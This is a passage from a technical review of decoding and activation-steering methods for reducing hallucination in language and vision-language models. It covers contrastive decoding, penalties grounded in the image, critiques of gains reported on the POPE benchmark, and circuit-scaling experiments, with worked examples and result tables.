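Every other token receives a score of minus infinity, so this is also a hard mask, built from the model's own probabilities. In the example, the unlikely token is $e^{1.0-3.0}$, or about 0.135, times as probable as the correct one. Li and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1, which keeps the unlikely token and leaves the error in place, whereas a cut-off of 0.2 removes the token.

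Raising the cut-off can remove correct tokens as well as implausible ones, because the constraint uses only the probabilities the model assigns. In the theatre example, "1931" is 0.67 times as probable as "1948", so either cut-off keeps it. If the model had given "1948" a higher probability and the ratio had been 0.15, a cut-off of 0.2 would have removed "1931", the year given in the article.

The constraint also stops the subtraction from affecting the output when the model is confident. With *c* = 0.1, once the top token has more than about 91 per cent of the probability, no other token can have a tenth as much, so the top token is the only candidate left. This protects confident correct answers but also lets confident errors through.

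Shi and colleagues' formula has no cut-off. For summaries, they sample from the adjusted distribution, keeping only the most probable tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. This does not help in the example because the subtraction has already ranked the unlikely token first. HAVE, by Tong and colleagues, raises the scores of words found in the source. To limit the damage, it boosts only tokens among a fixed number of the model's top-ranked candidates.

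### Subtracting only when the model is uncertain

Entropy can decide when to subtract. Van der Poel and colleagues use the score

$$\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}\{H \ge \tau\} \cdot \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The term in braces equals 1 if the entropy *H* of the normal run is at or above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise, so the model decodes as usual when the entropy is below τ. The constant λ has the same role as *a*. Dividing every score in the contrastive formula by 1 + *a* leaves the tokens in the same order, so for greedy decoding λ is equivalent to *a*/(1 + *a*), and *a* = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5.

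This kind of gate would handle both examples above correctly. With two candidates, the entropy is 0.67 for the theatre's opening year and 0.37 for the well-learned fact. If the threshold τ and λ were both 0.5, the system would subtract in the first case and write "1931". In the second, it would leave the scores unchanged and keep the correct token. In a real model, entropy is computed over the whole vocabulary and differs between models, so van der Poel and colleagues had to search for suitable values of τ and λ.

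The 2022 results from Van der Poel and colleagues support the gate more clearly than the subtraction. Scoring by mutual information at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, by 3.13 per cent, while the gated version lowered it by 0.98 per cent. It is much less certain that the summaries became more accurate, because the two automatic measures of factuality disagreed. The first rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the weaker summariser and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART. The second fell from 0.221 to 0.193 for the weaker summariser and from 0.232 to 0.227 for BART. Van der Poel and colleagues put more trust in the first because its classifier was trained on the same kind of BBC summary. That is reasonable, but even on that measure the improvement for BART is tiny.

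The subtraction also pushed down tokens that the article supported. When van der Poel and colleagues rescored the annotated reference summaries with BART, supported tokens fell by an average of 275 places in the vocabulary ranking, compared with 395 for unsupported tokens and 552 for the first tokens of unsupported spans.

A fixed threshold treats an entropy just below τ very differently from one just above it. Zhuang and colleagues avoid this abrupt change by multiplying their correction by tanh(λ*H*), which rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as the entropy *H* grows. However, they correct the hidden state rather than the logits.

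Entropy describes the whole distribution, so it can show that the model is uncertain without showing which candidate lacks support. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) check the particular word the model has produced. They found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave invented objects about as much visual attention as real ones, so the amount of attention could not separate the two. The content of the attended regions was more useful. When the model mentioned a real suitcase, the logit lens decoded those regions into tokens such as "suit" and "lug". When the model mentioned a mobile phone that was not there, the logit lens produced no matching word.

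Their system flags an object if the image regions that receive the most attention do not decode to its name or a close synonym. It then hides those regions and generates the description again. In a sample of 500 images, about two thirds of the invented objects disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something blurred or ambiguous. The other third remained, and the model's attention moved elsewhere in the image. For these, the system strengthens the words that the attended regions do support, so that they can compete with the words the model predicts from context.

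### Penalties with an upper limit

Contrastive subtraction can change a token's logit by any amount, so an unlikely word can overtake a correct one. ReWEIGH, described in *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026), never raises a logit. It lowers a token's logit by at most a fixed amount β, and only if the image supports the token less than images usually do.

The method first measures how strongly the image supports each word. A vision-language model receives an image as a series of visual tokens, each with its own position in the network. ReWEIGH applies the logit lens to every visual position at a late layer, which ranks the entire vocabulary at each one. The evidence for token *v* is its average reciprocal rank over the set of positions *P*:

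$$E(v) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{j \in P} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_j(v)}$$

A position where the word ranks first adds 1 to the sum, and a position where it ranks hundredth adds 0.01. Jeong and colleagues use ranks because probabilities are hard to compare between positions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probability of the tenth-ranked word varied widely between positions in the same image, with the 90th percentile typically 13.8 times the 10th.

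Some words rank high on almost any picture, so the same value of *E* can be strong evidence for one word and weak evidence for another. The method therefore needs a reference value for each token. Jeong and colleagues ran each model on 500 unlabelled photographs and recorded *E*(*v*) whenever *v* was a plausible next token. The reference *b*(*v*) is the median of those values. During generation, a token's logit becomes

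$$z'(v) = z(v) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{b(v) - E(v)}{b_0},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here $b_0$ is the median of the recorded values across all tokens, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The penalty applies only to the most probable tokens, those that together hold 90 per cent of the probability, with a minimum of 2 tokens and a maximum of 50. Tokens without a reliable reference keep their original scores.

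Jeong and colleagues recorded one step in which LLaVA-1.5-7B was about to mention cars in a picture that had none. The table lists five of the 22 candidates, with their evidence and reference values in thousandths. Here β was 1.1 and $b_0$ was 3.2 thousandths.

| Candidate | Original logit | Evidence | Reference | Penalty | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cars" | 17.00 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 1.10 | 15.90 |
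| "people" | 16.36 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 1.10 | 15.26 |
| "traffic" | 16.34 | 40.5 | 7.0 | 0 | 16.34 |
| "pal" | 15.70 | 72.9 | 124.8 | 1.10 | 14.60 |
| "ped" | 15.04 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 0.12 | 14.92 |

The evidence for "cars" fell so far below its reference that the token received the full penalty. "Traffic" was above its reference, so it kept its score and moved into first place. The caption then mentioned the traffic lights that were in the picture. The word fragment "pal" shows a drawback of the rule. It had the most evidence of the five tokens, but its reference was even higher. Because the same $b_0$ divides every shortfall, a token with a high reference can reach the full penalty when its evidence is only moderately below normal, as "pal" did at 42 per cent below.

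A penalty of 1.1 divides a token's odds by about 3. "Cars" began only 1.9 times as probable as "traffic", so the penalty reversed their order. If "cars" had been four times as probable, greedy decoding would still have written it. This limit also protects correct tokens, such as the one in the earlier example, which led the unlikely token by 2.0, too much for a penalty of 1.1 to reverse.

Jeong and colleagues tested the method by asking models to describe 500 photographs in detail and comparing the objects in each description with human annotations. The table covers six of the 11 models, first with ordinary decoding and then with ReWEIGH. The last column gives the share of annotated objects that the descriptions mentioned, since a model can also avoid errors by leaving objects out.

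| Model | Descriptions with an invented object | Object mentions that were invented | Annotated objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.6% → 44.8% | 15.6% → 12.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 34.0% → 32.6% | 8.7% → 7.8% | 64.8% → 63.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 49.6% → 46.0% | 14.0% → 12.5% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% → 25.4% | 9.6% → 7.5% | 58.2% → 58.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.0% → 50.6% | 9.5% → 9.2% | 72.0% → 70.8% |
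| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59.4% → 54.6% | 10.9% → 10.2% | 75.3% → 74.6% |

Both error rates fell in all 11 models, which is good evidence that the effect is real, but it is modest. About half of the descriptions by the two largest models in the table still contained an invented object, and nine of the 11 models mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there. The figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B probably overstates the effect slightly. Jeong and colleagues chose β = 1.1 using other photographs, but it happened to give the best test-set result for that layer. With β at 1.0 and 1.2, 46.2 and 46.8 per cent of descriptions contained an invented object, so a reduction of about six percentage points seems more realistic than eight.

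The team also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Using a single reference for all tokens raised the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B descriptions with an invented object to 58.4 per cent, which was worse than no intervention. Removing the upper limit reduced that share to 39.2 per cent, but some descriptions got stuck in loops, and one named the same object 122 times. The proportion of object mentions that were invented also nearly doubled, to 29.7 per cent.

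Using evidence from the wrong photograph still lowered the share to 50.2 per cent, achieving almost a third of the full improvement. Some of the benefit therefore comes from discouraging certain words whatever the picture shows, and the rest depends on the image. Even with the right evidence, changing one word changes the text that follows. Compared with ordinary decoding, ReWEIGH removed 329 mentions of invented objects from the LLaVA-1.5-7B descriptions but introduced 198 new ones.

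ReWEIGH doesn't require a second run of the model. Once it has computed the evidence for an image, it adds about 1.3 per cent to the time per token. However, it requires access to the model's internal states, and Jeong and colleagues calibrated it separately for each model. It made almost no difference to short answers. On 14,216 yes/no questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was 71.96 per cent both with and without it.

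## Do the reported gains from contrastive decoding hold up?

The main evidence for contrastive decoding in image models is higher scores on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about photographs. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that a method can raise its POPE score without reducing hallucination. They examined visual contrastive decoding (VCD) and two related methods that weaken the second run in other ways. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) puts a misleading instruction before the prompt, while self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that get the least attention in early layers.

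A typical POPE question is "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object in the photo and half name an absent one. The benchmark has three parts of 3,000 questions each, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random part uses any object, the popular part uses objects that are common in the photo collection, and the adversarial part uses objects that often appear alongside those in the photo. POPE has versions for three photo collections, COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. Accuracy counts hallucinations (wrong "yes" answers) and oversights (wrong "no" answers) equally.

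### A shift towards "yes"

VCD adds noise to the picture to bring out the model's guesses from context, but Yin and colleagues found that the noise made the model answer "no" more often. On the random part of COCO, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2 per cent of questions with the clean picture and 28.2 per cent with the noisy one, probably because the noise hid objects that were there. Because VCD subtracts the scores from the noisy picture, which favour "no", it makes "yes" more likely, even for objects that are absent.

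Such a shift can raise accuracy without improving the model's perception. In the invented example below, the margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", so the model answers "yes" when the margin is positive. The shift adds 0.8 to every margin.

| Question | Object in picture? | Margin and answer before | Margin and answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3.0, "yes" | 3.8, "yes" |
| 2 | Yes | 1.2, "yes" | 2.0, "yes" |
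| 3 | Yes | −0.3, "no" (wrong) | 0.5, "yes" |
| 4 | Yes | −0.6, "no" (wrong) | 0.2, "yes" |
| 5 | No | −0.5, "no" | 0.3, "yes" (wrong) |
| 6 | No | −1.5, "no" | −0.7, "no" |
| 7 | No | −2.4, "no" | −1.6, "no" |
| 8 | No | −3.1, "no" | −2.3, "no" |

The model now gets seven questions right instead of six, although the shift ignores the picture. It also hallucinates once (question 5), which it did not do before. The gain depends on the model having answered "no" too often before the shift. If the margins for the four absent objects had been −0.2, −0.5, −0.7 and −1.5, as might happen with objects that often appear in such scenes, the same shift would have reduced the number of right answers from six to five.

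Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that only favour "yes". One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO under greedy decoding, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding only | 87.1% (39.2%) | 85.8% (40.4%) | 83.6% (42.6%) |
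| VCD | 88.6% (46.4%) | 86.2% (48.8%) | 81.9% (53.1%) |
| SID | 87.9% (42.4%) | 85.1% (45.1%) | 82.3% (47.9%) |
| Sham: prompt favours "yes" | 87.6% (40.2%) | 86.2% (41.6%) | 83.7% (44.0%) |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% (44.2%) | 87.3% (46.5%) | 83.6% (50.1%) |

Changing the model's answer to "yes" when "yes" and "no" were almost equally likely beat VCD on all three parts. On the adversarial part of GQA, where the model already answered "yes" 54 per cent of the time, VCD and both sham methods lowered accuracy.

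Since half of the correct answers are "yes", the two percentages in each cell show how often the model claimed to see an absent object. VCD raised that rate from 2.1 to 7.8 per cent on the random part and from 9.0 to 21.2 per cent on the adversarial part. It therefore caused more hallucinations even where it improved accuracy most. The accuracy gain came from present objects, of which the model recognised 85.0 per cent, up from 76.3.

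### The plausibility constraint on its own

Many papers on contrastive decoding sample their answers, and in that setting the plausibility constraint can prevent errors by itself. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether a picture contained a mobile phone. It gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 per cent, and "yes" 8.8 per cent. Greedy decoding would always choose "no", but sampling would choose "yes" about one time in eleven. A plausibility cut-off of 0.1 removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no". This prevents the sampling error without improving the model's perception of the picture.

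Yin and colleagues therefore tested a third sham, which samples with the constraint but without any subtraction. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | GQA random | GQA adversarial | COCO random | COCO adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8% | 75.1% | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 85.4% | 76.3% | 85.4% | 81.8% |
| Sampling with VCD and the constraint | 86.6% | 76.4% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
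| Greedy decoding only | 89.4% | 80.9% | 87.1% | 83.6% |

Yin and colleagues claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain. That is true of the adversarial parts, but on the random part of COCO the constraint accounts for only 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain. The shift towards "yes" probably accounts for much of the rest, since the model answers "no" too often on those questions.

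They also say that the constraint reduces sampling to greedy search, which overstates its effect. It closes only about half of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on COCO, and less than a third on GQA. With a cut-off of 0.1, if the model gives one answer a probability of 70% and the other 30%, both pass and the choice is still random. Their practical point still holds, because plain greedy decoding beats sampled VCD in three of the four columns and doesn't need a second run.

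### Does the correction depend on the error?

VCD could work differently from a sham that matches its score. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which handle images as well as text.) They took the COCO questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes", about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly, and measured how far each method moved the margin. A method that corrects hallucinations should push the wrong answers towards "no" and leave the correct ones alone.

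VCD pushed 96.5 per cent of the wrong answers further towards "yes". The size of its shift separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Labelling mistakes could make VCD look less selective than it is, as *DASH* (2025) reports that they account for many apparent false positives on POPE. However, a correction that Bendre and colleagues designed to be selective reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the same questions, so bad labels are unlikely to explain VCD's result.

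The results for the other two methods qualify the claims of Yin and colleagues. ICD moved answers slightly towards "no", so not every contrastive method leans towards "yes". SID raised the margin by an average of 3.11 for correct answers and 1.61 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69. Bendre and colleagues consider this too weak to be useful, because whether an answer was wrong explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in SID's shifts. But that figure would be low in any case, because only 7 per cent of the answers are wrong. The AUROC is a fairer measure and suggests that SID is somewhat selective.

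SID's selectivity added little to its accuracy. Greedy decoding scored 85.5 per cent, VCD and ICD both scored 85.0, and SID scored 85.9. Bendre and colleagues then replaced each method's shifts with their average, so that every question received the same shift. This raised VCD to 86.5 per cent and SID to 86.4, and lowered ICD by 0.1 points. Varying the shift between questions had therefore made VCD and SID less accurate.

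Bendre and colleagues also tested captioning, where a bias towards answering "yes" cannot improve the results. The table gives CHAIR-S, the share of the 500 captions that mentioned at least one invented object. The middle three rows use sampling and a cut-off of 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
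| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding only | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The constraint alone did better than VCD in all three models and better than SID in two. Greedy decoding did best, but that comparison is uneven because the contrastive methods sampled their words. Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without subtraction, and subtraction still raised the share of captions with an invented object, from 21.6 per cent to 25.4 with VCD and 24.9 with SID.

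In another control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with random numbers of the same average and spread. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the random numbers did better than VCD (51.4 against 57.2 per cent; lower is better) and about as well as SID (51.5 against 51.8).

They also report that in every combination of model and method, the subtraction raised the scores of most of the invented objects that ended up in captions. Some of this may be a selection effect, since a word with a raised score is more likely to appear. Looking at the ten leading candidates at each step largely avoids that problem. Among these candidates, the scores of real and invented objects mostly moved in the same direction in seven of the nine combinations. Only SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B clearly showed the intended pattern, raising the scores of 59 per cent of real objects and lowering those of 61 per cent of invented ones.

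### The case for the defence

The evidence against VCD is strong, but other contrastive methods may hold up better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, designed a test in which neither a bias towards "yes" nor the constraint can help. The model sees a photograph and five object names, only one of which is correct in the main version. The researchers read the logits before any constraint applied and checked whether the subtraction increased the correct object's lead over the false ones. They included AvisC, which builds its weakened run by altering image tokens according to the model's attention. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71.1 per cent of the questions correctly without any subtraction.

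| Method | Lead increased | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy | Accuracy at triple strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Tripling the strength of the correction is a useful check, because a correction that usually favours the right answer should help more when it is stronger. ICD and AvisC pass this check, but VCD and SID do not. AvisC also improved accuracy in the three other models that Chen and colleagues tested, whereas ICD lowered it in both InstructBLIP models. On POPE, AvisC raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4 to 76.0 per cent and lowered the share of absent objects it claimed to see from 8.1 to 7.0 per cent, whereas a uniform shift towards "yes" or "no" would have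 moved both shares in the same direction.

This is good evidence that AvisC's subtraction carries information about the image. It is less certain whether the subtraction beats greedy decoding, because Chen and colleagues describe their accuracy figures for the five-option test as sampling accuracy.

Some developers report gains over a greedy baseline. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) presents a decoding method that still improved POPE and caption scores for LLaVA-1.5 when every method used greedy decoding. *RSHallu* (2026) covers models that interpret satellite and aerial images, including GeoChat, whose overall performance improved by 6.35 per cent with greedy decoding and 6.48 per cent with sampling after a decoding correction. The improvement was largest on questions about whether an object exists, and a bias towards one answer would affect results on those questions. Comparing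 against a greedy baseline rules out the constraint as the cause of a gain, but it doesn't rule out such a bias.

Newer methods are designed to avoid a uniform shift by adjusting the correction during generation. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes two of them. DeCoRe contrasts a language model with a version of it with some attention heads masked, and uses entropy to guide the contrast. CATCH detects signs of hallucination and adapts the contrast for each token. ReWEIGH also calibrates its penalty for each token. Its gains were in captions, so a bias towards answering "yes" cannot explain them.

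### DoLa on ten language models

DoLa compares layers of a text model, so these objections do not directly apply to it. Chuang and colleagues first tested it only on models from the original Llama family, so the doubt is whether it works on others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) re-tested it on ten models from seven families, ranging from about 7 to 72 billion parameters. They searched for the best settings for each model, which should favour DoLa.

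On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised accuracy from 26 to 32 per cent for the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and from 23 to 26 per cent for Pythia. Accuracy did not change for five models and fell for three, including the largest, Qwen 2 72B, which dropped from 44 to 39 per cent. On FACTOR, where the model must pick the correct continuation of a news text, the original Llama gained 5 points and no other model gained more than 1.

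Part of the original gain came from a scoring error. Chuang and colleagues added up DoLa's raw scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour or penalise an answer because of its length. On a TruthfulQA measure that allows several correct answers, the original Llama appeared to improve from 0.41 to 0.64. With the correct calculation it reached 0.52, still a substantial gain.

Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa fails in most models because early layers do not favour wrong answers as the method assumes. In the models they examined, correct and incorrect answers both had very low probabilities until the same layer, where both rose sharply. If an early layer gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same tiny probability, subtracting the logarithm of that probability from their final scores leaves their order unchanged. The re-test used only multiple-choice questions, so DoLa could still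 affect free text differently.

### What a credible test needs

A new method should beat greedy decoding without subtraction. If it samples its output, it should also be compared with sampling that uses the same cut-off but no subtraction. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports large gains on POPE from sampled answers with a cut-off of 0.1, but it lacks this comparison, so readers cannot tell how much the subtraction contributed. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) avoids the problem by using greedy decoding as its baseline.

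For yes/no questions, researchers need to report the error rates for present and absent objects separately and compare the method with a constant shift. They should also count the correct answers that the method spoils, as Yin and colleagues recommend. For captions, an easy control is to replace the subtraction with random numbers. The length limit must also be the same in every condition, because *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) found that hallucination rates rise when models are allowed to write more.

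Scores from different papers are a poor substitute for running the baseline again. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) reports that published baseline F1 scores for the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, range from 73.5 to 82.1 on the adversarial part of POPE. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds. One possible cause of the spread is how the evaluation code reads the answer. The vocabulary has several tokens for "yes" and "no", and the model always chose the capitalised forms with a leading space. When Jayakumar and Thilak instead compared the logits of the lower-case forms without a space, 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers counted as "yes", and F1 fell from 82.2 to 76.1.

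That difference is larger than the gains on the adversarial part in five of the six papers Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the six states how it read the answers, so the finding does not show that any particular gain is false. Jayakumar and Thilak also tried nine corrections of their own on the adversarial part, three of them contrastive, and none beat greedy decoding once they read the answers properly. Errors in POPE's labels also affect results. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects them, which noticeably changed how models ranked.

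## How are activations suppressed?

A method that changes activations acts before the network computes its token scores. Its designer has to choose a target inside the network and an operation to apply to it.

### Finding a target

One common target is a direction in the residual stream. A researcher collects hidden states from two sets of examples, such as false and correct answers, averages each set and subtracts:

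$$d = \mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}$$

If hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for false answers and (1, 2) for correct ones, the difference would be (4, 0). Scaling this to length 1 gives *d* = (1, 0). Moving a hidden state in the opposite direction to *d* should make it more like those of correct answers.

The weights *w* of a linear probe give another direction, the one along which the probe's score rises fastest. A probe gives less weight to numbers that vary widely within each set, while the difference of means ignores this variation. The two directions are the same if activations vary equally in every direction, so *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference of means as a special case of a probe.

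A single direction can mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate them by expressing each activation vector as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a very large set. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies an SAE with about 65,000 latents to the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, which turns a picture into vectors. In one example, the model called a black apple red while a latent for red strawberries was strongly active. Suppressing that latent corrected the answer.

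Such examples show that a latent can affect the output, but not how to find the right one for a new picture. Lyu and colleagues also set whole groups of latents to zero. Removing the ten that are active on every image left accuracy on POPE almost unchanged, at 84.7 per cent, while removing those specific to each image lowered it from 84.6 to 63.1 per cent. They conclude that the image-specific latents are the main source of hallucinations. However, deleting information about the picture mainly made the model overlook objects that were there. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the share of present objects it missed rose from about 13 to 50 per cent, while the share of absent objects it claimed to see rose only from about 18 to 24 per cent.

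A circuit search looks for the components that influence an answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, ran one on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, testing each model on 1,000 questions from the adversarial part of POPE. They ran each question with the clean picture, then with enough noise to reduce accuracy to chance. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring the output of one attention or feed-forward sublayer to its value in the clean run. The sublayer's effect was the resulting increase in the correct answer's lead over the wrong one. For example, if the lead rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the effect was 0.6.

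Liu and colleagues then compared each sublayer's effect on questions where the model correctly denied that an object was present with its effect on questions where the model hallucinated the object. They assigned a sublayer to the "hallucination pathway" if its effect was clearly larger when the model hallucinated, and to the "grounding pathway" if its effect was clearly larger when the model answered correctly. The hallucination pathway had between 6 and 30 sublayers, depending on the model.

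### Operations on a vector

Suppose a hidden state is *h* = (3, 4) and the target direction is *d* = (1, 0). The amount of *h* along *d*, written *h·d*, is 3. The table shows five operations applied to this vector and to a second one, (0.5, 4), which has little of the target direction.

| Operation | Formula | Result for (3, 4) | Result for (0.5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale by 0.5 | $0.5\,h$ | (1.5, 2) | (0.25, 2) |
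| Project out *d* | $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$ | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Cap at 1 along *d* | $h - \max(0,\, h \cdot d - 1)\,d$ | (1, 4) | (0.5, 4) |
| Clamp to 1 along *d* | $h + (1 - h \cdot d)\,d$ | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Subtract 5*d* | $h - 5d$ | (−2, 4) | (−4.5, 4) |

Scaling shrinks the whole vector, including the part unrelated to the target direction. In practice, researchers usually scale the output of one neuron, head or sublayer before it is added to the residual stream, so the rest of the stream keeps its size. Projection removes the component along the target direction completely and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. A cap lowers that component only when it exceeds the limit, whereas a clamp to a fixed value also raises it when it is below that value. Subtraction moves every vector by the same distance, even if it contained little of the target.

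### Leaving the natural range

If ordinary inputs produce values between 0 and 6 along *d*, both results of the subtraction lie outside that range. Later layers learned to process the states that occur in training, so their response to a value of −2 is hard to predict. Checking each number separately can miss an unusual state. Both numbers in the projected vector (0, 4) are within their ranges, but the vector is unusual if ordinary states with a second number of 4 always have a first number of at least 2.

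*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce. Because prompts consist of discrete tokens, their states are separate points in a continuous space. If a steering vector computed as a difference of means shifts one of these points, the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero. Even a vector designed to reproduce another prompt's state at one token will almost surely fail to do so at the next.

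The experiments used three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and two steering vectors, one that controls refusal and one for an "evil" persona. A search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the prompt that produced a set of activations. It recovered the original prompts from unaltered activations but found no match for the first token of any steered prompt. Even under strong steering, the closest token was usually the original one, so the steered activations did not resemble those of a different prompt.

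The theorem concerns exact matches, so it would apply equally to subtracting 0.001*d*, which would hardly affect the output. It does not show how far a steered state is from natural ones or whether the resulting text is worse. It also covers only added vectors, not projection or scaling, and does not account for rounding in real computers.

Zhuang and colleagues instead measured the distance from each altered state to its nearest neighbours among states from normal decoding. They set a threshold that classed 150 of 3,000 unaltered LLaVA states as unusual. When they expressed VCD's subtraction as a shift of the final hidden state, 2,589 states were unusual at a strength of 0.5 and all 3,000 at a strength of 1. With ICD, 1,887 were unusual at a strength of 1. Yet ICD at its recommended settings raised LLaVA's accuracy on all three parts of POPE, so unusual states are a warning sign but don't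 prove harm.

### Steering attention heads

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) is an early method for obtaining more truthful answers from a language model by changing its activations. It trains a probe on each attention head and, while the model writes, adds the probe's direction to the output of the heads whose probes work best:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat{w}$$

Here *a* is the head's output, $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. The strength α is therefore measured in standard deviations.

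Liu and colleagues adapted the method to their five vision-language models. They trained their probes to recognise hallucination, so reducing hallucination usually required a negative α. The table shows the results of steering 96 heads of InternVL3-8B on 100 POPE questions.

| Strength α | Absent objects claimed (of 50) | Present objects missed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 37 | 1 |
| 0 (no steering) | 10 | 3 |
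| −5 | 8 | 3 |
| −10 | 5 | 3 |
| −15 | 3 | 5 |
| −20 | 3 | 11 |

Moderate steering removed half of the hallucinations with no downside. Strengthening it from −15 to −20 removed no more hallucinations and made the model miss six more objects.

On separate test questions, with the best setting for each model, the method reduced the share of absent objects reported as present by 11 percentage points in InternVL3-8B, 7 in Llama-3.2-Vision, 1.5 in Qwen3-VL and 0.5 in the other two. Qwen3-VL did best with a positive α, so the sign of α needs testing on each model.

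### Scaling a hallucination circuit

Liu and colleagues' main intervention multiplies the output of each sublayer in the hallucination pathway by 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They chose the factor for each model using 100 questions. In LLaVA, halving the output of all 30 sublayers lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they halved only the ten with the strongest association. The table gives the results. Its column for missed objects is derived from the other two, assuming that half of the questions name a present object, as in POPE as a whole.

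| Model | Sublayers and factor | Absent objects claimed | Present objects missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12, × 0.25 | 8.4% → 4.0% | 15.2% → 21.6% | 88.2% → 87.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 10, × 0.5 | 5.0% → 3.0% | 18.0% → 20.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 20, × 0.5 | 18.4% → 4.4% | 12.0% → 26.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6, × 0.5 | 15.6% → 5.6% | 7.6% → 21.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% |
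| InternVL3-14B | 16, × 0.5 | 15.5% → 9.0% | 8.5% → 15.5% | 88.0% → 87.8% |

Liu and colleagues describe this as a 40 to 76 per cent reduction in hallucination for a loss of at most 2 points of accuracy. But accuracy held steady only because the models correctly rejected more absent objects, which roughly offset the additional present objects they missed. Llama-3.2-Vision, which has the largest reduction in the table, missed more than twice as many present objects as before. A shift towards answering "no" would produce the same pattern. Much of VCD's apparent gain similarly came from a shift towards "yes".

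Scaling the same number of random sublayers increased hallucination by an average of 3 points in the three models tested, so it matters which sublayers the intervention weakens. This doesn't settle whether the chosen sublayers promote hallucination in particular or "yes" answers in general. On AMBER, another benchmark, scaling the chosen sublayers reduced errors about relations between objects by 36 to 47 per cent in three models. However, the correct answer to all of these questions is "no", so a general shift towards "no" would also reduce these errors. Errors about attributes such as colour hardly changed in three of the five models, which is some evidence against a uniform shift.

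The study uses scaling to test whether the circuit causes errors. Liu and colleagues say scaling is not ready to be deployed as a mitigation method.

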